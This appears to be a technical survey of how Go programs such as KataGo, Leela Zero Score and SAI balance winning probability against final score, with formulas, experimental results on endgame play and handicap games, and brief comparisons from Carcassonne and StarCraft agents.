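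Resetting x₀ also means KataGo doesn't try to win back points it has already lost. After it loses five points, the next search starts from the lower forecast. Under the formula, losing 20 points at once therefore lowers utility by 0.258, while losing five points on each of four turns lowers it by a total of 0.328.

Wu says the bonus is meant for analyzing human games and for handicap play. Even when a game is decided, the bonus favors a move that keeps all the points over one that loses two. A player who gives a handicap starts far behind, and the bonus rewards reducing the deficit while waiting for the opponent's mistakes. About 5% of KataGo's training games were handicap games. Wu does not claim that the bonus wins more even games, and no ablation run tests it separately. The bonus's weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 after that.

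### Average score and lead

KataGo also showed users its score forecast, and many of them misread it. In the Go forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, dfan, Yakago and TelegraphGo discussed the problem with Wu, who posts as lightvector.

Wu's example is a losing position with two candidate moves. One move leads to a calm endgame and a certain loss by about 4 points. The other starts a complicated fight that KataGo occasionally wins but usually loses heavily, losing by 20 points on average. KataGo chooses the fight, so its score forecast is −20, although 4 extra points would make the game even.

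The formula determines how likely the fight must be to win before KataGo chooses it. If x₀ is −20, the calm move finishes 16 points above it and earns a bonus of about 0.22 with c at 0.5. If the fight counts as a 20-point loss in the bonus, KataGo prefers it only if it wins more than about 11% of the time, or about 9% with c at 0.4. If the calm move never wins, an outcome-only program would choose the fight however small its chance of winning. The bonus therefore makes KataGo gamble less when it is behind, but doesn't stop it altogether.

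According to the notes for KataGo version 1.3, *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation*, older networks might forecast a 20-point win if Black received a free extra stone at the start, although the stone is worth only about 14 points, twice the fair komi. The other six points came from the risks White takes in self-play to catch up, which lose it points on average. Since this version, KataGo has displayed the lead, which is the change in komi, in points, that would make the game fair.

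The average score also varied between training runs. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu explains that some runs happened to produce slightly more aggressive networks, and that small differences in style add up over a game. The lead should be more stable. For example, passing on the first move should always lose between 13 and 15 points.

Wu kept the average score in the utility because replacing it with the lead might undermine the mathematical basis for adding the score to the value of winning. KataGo therefore displays the lead but uses the average score when choosing moves.

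In an example from the documentation of KataGo's analysis engine, Black leads by 8.2 points, the average self-play score is 10.4 and Black's chance of winning is 86.7%. The total utility is 0.751. If winning has the default weight, it accounts for 0.733 of this total, and the score bonus adds only 0.018. The bonus is small because KataGo measures the score against a forecast that already includes most of the lead. It matters mainly when the search compares moves with different expected scores.

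### The current settings

Later versions split the bonus into a static part, with a fixed centre, and a dynamic part, whose centre moves with the forecast. KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, gives the static part a weight of 0.10, the dynamic part 0.30 and winning 1.0. The two score weights add up to 0.4, the same as c in most of the original run. The release notes from August 2024 through version 1.16.5, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), mention no change to the bonus.

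The dynamic part also has a scale of 0.75. If this multiplies the width of the board, the curve covers 14.25 points instead of 19. A point near the centre is then worth 0.3 × (2/π) / 14.25, or 0.0134, the same as in the original formula with c at 0.4. The narrower curve gives less weight to large swings in the score. The static part adds a little to the value of each point.

KataGo now shifts the centre of the dynamic part from the forecast 20% of the way towards zero, up to a limit. If the forecast is a win by 20 points, the centre is at 16, and KataGo is slightly above the steepest part of the curve. Losing five points then lowers the dynamic part by about a fifth more than gaining five points raises it, which slightly favours safe moves. If the forecast is a loss by 20, the centre is at −16 and this difference is reversed, which slightly favours risks.

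For handicap games, KataGo now has a more direct tool than the score bonus. Version 1.3 introduced networks trained partly on games in which one side searched more than the other, so that the stronger side learned to fight and the weaker side learned to play safely. A setting specifies the difference in strength and changes the network's estimates of both the winner and the score. At the setting's maximum of 3, KataGo plays as if it had 2³, or 8, times as many playouts as its opponent. By default, KataGo adjusts the setting according to the handicap and komi. Leela's contempt is also based on the assumption of a weaker opponent.

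Other default settings make KataGo finish games more as people expect. One gives it a slight incentive to fill neutral points and to pass when nothing is left to gain, instead of playing in its own territory. Another removes moves that only delay a loss. The documentation also includes instructions for using a separate network, trained on human games, to make KataGo play in a human style but more strongly than the players it imitates. One optional step raises the static score weight from 0.10 to 0.5, so that points matter much more relative to winning.

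KataGo's developers have also started to collect finer training targets. Since April 2025, the program has recorded the predicted chance of winning and the predicted score after each move the search examines. The developers said at the time that the networks did not yet use this data.

### Against perfect endgame play

Near the end of a Go game, the open areas are often separate, and an exact solver can find the best play in each one. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. They began with 22 puzzles from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In every puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used versions of the puzzles in which safe stones clearly separate the open areas, positions from perfectly played games that started from some of the puzzles, and simplified versions of one puzzle.

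The tests used a weak network with 6 blocks and a strong one with 18, without search and with a search of 100 visits. The table gives the average share of correct moves over five runs.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| 22 puzzles with separated areas | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
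| 126 positions from perfect games | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84% | 98.3% |
| 371 simplified positions | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The original puzzles usually have only one or two correct moves, while many of the easier positions have between 4 and 10. When Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell, and several puzzles remained unsolved.

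KataGo misjudged two of the failed puzzles in different ways. The first has only one winning move, but KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, and after 25,600 visits almost all of the search was going to a losing move. In the second, KataGo found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one with a longer search, because it gave high estimates to both winning and losing moves.

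Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game positions and in all games from the simplified ones. That is a strong result for a program that learned from its own games, but a human expert who knows the mathematics of these endings could do better on the hard puzzles.

The researchers then compared two standards for a correct move. A minimax-optimal move keeps the best result that perfect play allows. An incentive-optimal move also makes the largest local improvement, which is close to the usual advice to play the biggest endgame move first. In 125 positions from perfect games where one improvement was clearly largest, the strong network with 100 visits chose a minimax-optimal move 97.6% of the time and an incentive-optimal one 85% of the time. In 345 simplified positions,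 the figures were 100% and 73.8%.

Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo mainly looks for any winning move and gives less weight to small differences between moves. AlphaGo's move 264 against Lee Sedol was similarly the smaller of two endgame moves, but in the positions Husna and Müller studied, the smaller move loses no points under perfect play. KataGo's objective does not favor the bigger move there, because two moves that lead to the same final score earn the same bonus.

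The puzzles are also a poor test for slack play, because White has only half a point to spare. Giving up a point loses the game, which lowers utility far more than any score bonus could raise it. KataGo's mistakes in these puzzles are errors of judgment that a larger bonus would not necessarily correct. The researchers report no comparison with the bonus switched off.

KataGo shares one of its mistakes with human learners. Corridors are narrow strips of empty points that each side wants to close off, and some of the easier endgames contain several long ones with nearly equal values. In these positions KataGo often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. Husna and Müller attribute this to the network not having learned the relative values of those moves.

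### Points that KataGo still gives away

KataGo's developers have never claimed that the bonus removes slack moves. In the notes for version 1.3, they warn that under Japanese-style rules the program may occasionally give up a point on an unnecessary defence when it is far enough ahead. Such a move loses a point because Japanese rules count only empty points and captured stones. Under the area scoring described at the start, filling in a point of secure territory late in the game loses nothing.

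The formula predicts this behaviour. With c at 0.4 and scores known with certainty, one point is worth about 0.7 percentage points of win probability. If KataGo estimates a 1% chance that, without the extra stone, its group will die and it will lose the game, it defends. The move is worth the lost point if the estimate is right. If the group was already safe, KataGo has lost a point because the network or search misjudged the group. A person with the same lead might make the same choice without putting a number on the risk.

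The default search may also be too short to find the best endgame move in some positions. The example settings file cuts the search to 40% of its usual length when KataGo's chance of winning exceeds 95%, which makes it play faster against people. With the file's limit of 500 visits, that leaves 200 visits in the positions where slack moves used to appear. Users can switch this off for controlled matches.

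The documentation says that KataGo "isn't perfectly score-maximizing", which is why it recommends using the lead rather than the average score. Neither the project nor Husna and Müller count how many points KataGo gives up in games it is winning. Someone could measure this by playing the same network with its normal settings and with both score weights at zero, then comparing the points the leader loses in each. The network's policy would still come from games played for points as well as wins, so the experiment would test the bonus's effect on search but not on learning.

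## Leela Zero Score and SAI: making score the goal

KataGo limits its score bonus so that a certain win is always worth more than a certain loss. A more radical approach is to train a program on the score difference alone. Many Go programmers believe that this does not work. Results from early programs such as Crazy Stone support this belief, but those programs judged positions by random playouts, not with a trained network. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) tests the belief on a program that learns by self-play.

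### Replacing the winner with the score

The researchers started from Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. They trained its value output to predict the final score difference instead of the winner, and named the result Leela Zero Score. It trained on 1.4 million self-play games on a 9 × 9 board. They compared it with SAI, a 9 × 9 program that a team with some of the same members had trained on wins and losses.

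Leela Zero Score learned to play sensible Go, but it was weaker than SAI throughout training. Its best network won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3000 and 15.5% against one rated 3500. After the first 200,000 games, the two programs improved at about the same pace, with Leela Zero Score roughly 1,500 Elo points behind. This gap opened in the early games, even though a final score contains more information than a win or a loss and might have been expected to give the program a faster start.

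By the Elo formula, a 1,500-point gap means that the strongest Leela Zero Score network would beat the strongest SAI network about once in 5,600 games. Nobody played those games, and the formula probably exaggerates the gap. It predicts that a program scoring 48% against an opponent rated 3000 would win about 5% of its games against one rated 3500, but Leela Zero Score won about three times as many. The ranking of the two programs is much more certain than the size of the gap.

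Carlo Metta, a co-author and strong amateur player, played 15 games against Leela Zero Score and won 14. He found that it rarely sacrificed points to improve its chances of winning and that it tried to gain more than balanced positions allowed. Metta knew how the team had trained it, so he may have been looking for these habits, but a program that maximises its average score should have both.

Suppose a program that maximizes its average score leads by 4.5 points and can give up 3 of them to protect a group. If it doesn't, the opponent has a 10% chance of killing the group, which would lose the program 20 points. Protecting the group guarantees a win by 1.5 points. Leaving it alone gives an average margin of 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 15.5 = 2.5 points, so the program leaves it alone and loses one game in ten from this position.

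### Why average scores mislead

In theory, a program that plays perfectly for points should also win every game it can. Go involves no chance, so if a player can force a win, the move that forces the highest score also wins.

A learning program doesn't know the score it can force. Its network learns from the average score of games between imperfect players, and its tree search averages those estimates again over many positions. A rare large win can then outweigh a frequent small one, as it could in programs that averaged playout scores:

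| Move | Possible results | Average score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wins by 0.5 in 90% of cases, loses by 0.5 in 10% | +0.4 | 90% |
| B | Wins by 40.5 in 20% of cases, loses by 5.5 in 80% | +3.7 | 20% |

A program that maximises the average plays B and usually loses.

When a program is behind, it makes the opposite mistake. In the revised version of their study, Pasqualini and colleagues show that a player who cares only about winning should treat uncertainty differently depending on who is ahead. The table assumes that final margins follow a bell curve.

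| Average margin | Chance of winning, standard deviation 5 | Chance of winning, standard deviation 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points ahead | 84% | 63% |
| 5 points behind | 16% | 37% |

A program trained to maximize the average score rates the two columns as equal, so it gains nothing by keeping the game quiet when ahead or complicating it when behind.

The revised study derives this for games with random events. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that it also applies to Go because a program's own errors make its games unpredictable. They checked this idea with a human expert and AlphaZero-style software, which is weaker evidence than the mathematical derivation. If they are right, the problem should shrink as a program gets stronger and its estimates become more accurate, but Leela Zero Score stopped improving long before that point.

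### Other differences between the two programs

Pasqualini and colleagues trained only one Leela Zero Score run. SAI's two runs on the same board settled on different opening moves, and the second lost some of its progress partway through, so chance and settings matter in this kind of training. The score run also stalled early. The researchers last enlarged its network after 900,000 games, and the next 400,000 brought no real improvement. Poor settings could have caused that as easily as the objective.

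The training pipeline also kept a rule from AlphaGo Zero that conflicted with the new objective. A new network replaced the current one by winning games against it, so a network that scored more points but won fewer games would not have passed. This rule could have held back training by rejecting networks that had improved at scoring. It could also have rejected the networks that took the worst risks for points, in which case the objective is more harmful than the results suggest.

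SAI promoted every new network without a test and varied the komi from game to game. It also received maps of illegal moves and of groups with one liberty left, which Leela Zero's original design lacked. The 1,500-point gap may therefore not come from the target alone.

The small board also limits the experiment. On a 9×9 board, the death of one group can decide the game and swing the score by half the board. A single group usually matters less on the full 19×19 board, but there are more fights and they are harder to read. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

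It is still the most direct evidence available, and it is consistent with the earlier results from playout programs. It does not show that score information is harmful. KataGo became much stronger by predicting the score while still playing mainly to win.

### Win probability at every komi

SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, gets information about points from wins and losses. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, introduced the method on a 7 × 7 board. Its network still proposes moves, but in place of one estimate of winning it produces two numbers, α and β, which give the chance of winning at any komi:

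chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, and x is the number of bonus points the player receives. In a normal game, x is −7.5 for Black and +7.5 for White. When α + x is zero, the chance of winning is 50%. β measures how sharply that chance changes with each point. It is low when the game is still open and high when the score is nearly settled.

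Suppose Black leads by 10 points on the board, which is 2.5 points after komi:

| Adjustment for Black | Chance of winning, β = 0.5 | Chance of winning, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 extra points | 94% | Almost 100% |
| None | 78% | 99% |
| 3 points fewer | 44% | 27% |

The last row is also Black's chance of winning the original game by more than 3 points. The network can therefore estimate the margin even though it was never trained to predict scores.

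Ordinary self-play is not enough to learn the two numbers. A game produces one result at one komi, and many pairs of numbers fit it equally well. A lead of 2.5 points with β at 0.5 and a lead of 12.5 with β at 0.1 both give a 78% chance of winning. The network can separate them only if it is trained on similar positions played out at different komi.

Morandin and colleagues branch self-play games, because giving one side a huge komi from the first move would produce strange games. After a game ends, the program picks some of its positions at random and starts a new game from each, setting the komi to cancel the estimated lead so that both sides again have an even chance of winning. For example, a position in which Black leads by 25 points becomes the start of a close game with a komi of about 25. The researchers could not get accurate estimates without this step.

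Branching also changes which moves affect the result. In an ordinary game where Black leads by 25 points, an outcome-only program learns almost nothing from the endgame, because Black wins whatever happens. In the branch, the objective still records only the winner, but a single point often decides the game, so one careless move can lose it.

The 7 × 7 experiments include a small sign that this worked. In one test position, White was 14.5 points ahead including komi and would win with any move, even a pass, but only one move kept the largest margin. SAI's networks chose that move more than 90% of the time when playing only to win. The most likely explanation is that the policy output had learned the best move from games in which it mattered.

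Another position contained a seki, an area where neither player can safely capture the other. Misreading it changes the score by up to 36 points. Leela Zero networks trained for the same board gave win estimates scattered almost evenly between 0 and 1, and no single estimate indicated uncertainty. SAI's estimates of the lead also varied a lot, but its low β indicated that the position was uncertain.

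### Aiming for a larger margin

Training on wins alone does not stop SAI from playing for points afterwards. At each turn the search can evaluate moves over a range of imaginary komi values instead of the real one. Two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, mark the ends of the range. At 0 the end sits at the real komi, and at 1 it sits at the komi that would make the current position even. In between, the program takes the komi at which its chance of winning would be

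λ × 50% + (1 − λ) × the real chance,

and does the same with μ. It then averages the chance of winning across the range.

The table shows the effect for a player who leads by 10 points after komi, with β at 0.5, and is considering a move that gives up one point.

| λ, μ | Value of keeping the point | Value of giving it up | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.4 |
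| 0.5, 0 | 92.7% | 88.9% | 3.8 |
| 1, 0 | 86.3% | 80.7% | 5.5 |
| 1, 1 | 50.0% | 37.8% | 12.2 |

With both settings at 0, SAI plays like Leela Zero, and a small error in its estimates could hide the loss of a point. With both at 1, it treats every position as even and plays greedily for points.

The idea is close to the dynamic komi that Baudiš tried in Pachi, but Pachi rescored random playouts, while SAI's network has learned how a change of komi affects the chance of winning. SAI also sets the range once, for the current board position, so that blunders in the search are fully penalized. If it set a new range for each position in the search, a line containing a blunder would receive extra imaginary points to make up for it.

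Morandin, Amato and colleagues tested these settings on the 9 × 9 board in *SAI*, a 2020 conference paper. They had trained SAI on that board using two ordinary computers, and the first run produced about 1.5 million games. For the test, they chose three strong networks and three weaker ones. They judged the weakest to be stronger than a strong amateur but below professional level. SAI switched to the new settings only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50%. The results below are averages for the three strong networks playing White.

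| λ, μ | Wins against an equal network | Average winning margin | Wins against the weakest network | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

White won most games between equal opponents because komi was 7.5, above the 7 that SAI estimates to be fair. Against the weakest network, the mildest setting added about 10 points to the margin without measurably reducing the win rate. Against an equal opponent, it lowered the win rate by 5 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by nearly 17, a trade-off similar to the one Leela Zero Score always made.

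The margins cover only games that SAI won, so a reckless setting looks better in those columns than it should. SAI also estimated most of the scores itself, because the losing side usually resigned before the end. The researchers had an expert check the method on 20 games.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) report in *SAI*, an extended account of the same project, that high values of λ and μ in self-play hurt performance, so they mostly trained with λ at 0 or 0.1 and μ at 0. On the 7 × 7 board, two runs that differed mainly in whether λ was 0 or 0.5 ended at nearly the same strength. SAI therefore learned almost entirely by playing to win, and it aimed for larger margins when choosing moves in test games.

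### Slack moves compared with Leela Zero

Morandin and colleagues also checked SAI's moves with human judges. They had a very strong 9 × 9 network for Leela Zero, which plays only to win, play White in 200 games against their weakest SAI network. It won them all. Their strongest SAI network, with λ at 1 and μ at 0, had won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent. The researchers drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs then independently estimated the final scores and marked any game in which the winner had played a suboptimal move.

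| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Games without a suboptimal move | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Games won when the two played each other | 359 of 400 | 41 of 400 |

The stronger program gave away more points, so slack moves are a poor sign of weakness. Because the judges did not know which program had played which game, their judgments are better evidence about style than Metta's impressions of Leela Zero Score. But the comparison covers only 40 games, and the two networks differed in training as well as in how they chose moves.

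The settings seem to matter in matches against people. In May 2019, SAI beat Hayashi Kozo, a 6-dan professional, in all three games. The researchers left λ and μ at 0 because they wanted to win, and they noticed that SAI played some suboptimal moves. The network could estimate the lead throughout those games, but the search gave no value to points beyond those needed to win.

### Handicap games

A Go handicap can be as small as letting the weaker player take Black without the usual komi. Programs that maximise their chance of winning play handicap games badly as White because every move seems to lose against an equal opponent, which is also why Leela needed contempt at knight odds. Many also work with only one komi, as AlphaGo did. Leela Zero trained only with a komi of 7.5, so it can't properly evaluate a game with the 6.5 that many professional events use.

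SAI's network can also play with other values of komi. Against the two weaker opponents, the strong networks gave up as many as six points and still won, on average, more than 70% of their games as White and more than 29% as Black. They could give up less against equal opponents, where Black won under 2% of games with a four-point disadvantage.

Two extra stones are a very large handicap on a 9 × 9 board. With almost no komi to compensate, the strong networks won only one game against the weakest network, but the games were about even when komi was 10.5 points.

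Morandin and colleagues expected that raising λ would help in bad positions, much as Baudiš had hoped when he let Pachi give itself imaginary points. In one severe two-stone setting, increasing λ to 0.5 raised the win rates of two of the three strong networks from under 5% to 12.0% and 22.5%. It had no noticeable effect on the third, and results in less extreme positions were inconsistent. Setting λ to 1 never helped further. The researchers suspect that much of SAI's handicap skill comes from its policy output, which was trained on branched games, and not from the imaginary komi.

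SAI also won four games of a five-game match with changing komi against Oh Chimin, a Korean 7-dan amateur whom the researchers rate as equal to a low-ranked professional. As White, it won with komi of 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5 and lost with komi of 1.5. In the last game it played Black, gave Oh a komi of 13.5, six points more than usual, and won by 1.5 points. Five games are too few to measure SAI's strength, but they show that the method works against a human player, not only against weaker versions of SAI.

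### Rewarding the rank of a result

SAI's user chooses λ, and KataGo's developer chose the weight of its score bonus. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, tried to avoid choosing a weight. Their program's reward for a game is the share of recent training games in which the player on the same side did worse. Someone must still rank the possible results, but need not decide how much better one is than another.

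Ranking reduces the averaging problem because no win can count for more than 1. Suppose 30% of recent games ended worse than a loss by 5.5, 48% worse than a loss by 0.5, 52% worse than a win by 0.5 and 98% worse than a win by 40.5. Move A from the earlier table is then worth 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.52, and move B is worth 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44. The program therefore plays A.

The weakness is that a narrow win and a narrow loss are only 0.04 apart, so the program may risk a narrow win for a chance at a better rank. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also tested a version with a fixed jump between losses and wins, but this again requires someone to choose a number.

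They tried both on a small board game in which each player has one chess king and tries to reach the other side or capture the opposing king. The secondary goal was to win quickly. Agents rewarded only for winning often delayed in won positions until the game timed out as a draw, and even at the end of training they did not resist as long as possible when losing. Agents trained with the ranked reward took longer to start learning, because at first there were no earlier games to rank results against, but they then learned to win quickly. Schmidt and colleagues proposed Go as a next step, so their results do not yet cover margins in a game that complicated.

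### Games where points work better

Rewarding a program for its score can work better than rewarding it only for the result. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a tree search in Carcassonne, where players lay tiles and collect points for roads and cities throughout the game. Both versions used 400 simulations per move, but one was rewarded by the score difference and the other by +1, 0 or −1 for the result. The score version won 48 games and lost 2 when moving second, and won 45 and lost 4 when moving first.

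Neither version learned anything, so this result is better evidence about search than about training. With so few simulations, win counts distinguish poorly between moves, as they did for playout programs in Go, while every point collected changes the average score. Carcassonne players also keep the points they have scored, whereas a Go player can lose a large lead by losing one group.

Outcome-only and score-based rewards both had drawbacks in the StarCraft experiments of *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018). An agent that learned from wins and losses did well against easy opponents but poorly against a hard one, where a handcrafted reward worked better. An agent rewarded with the game's own running score sometimes kept raising its score, even against an easy opponent, and missed the best moment to attack the enemy base.
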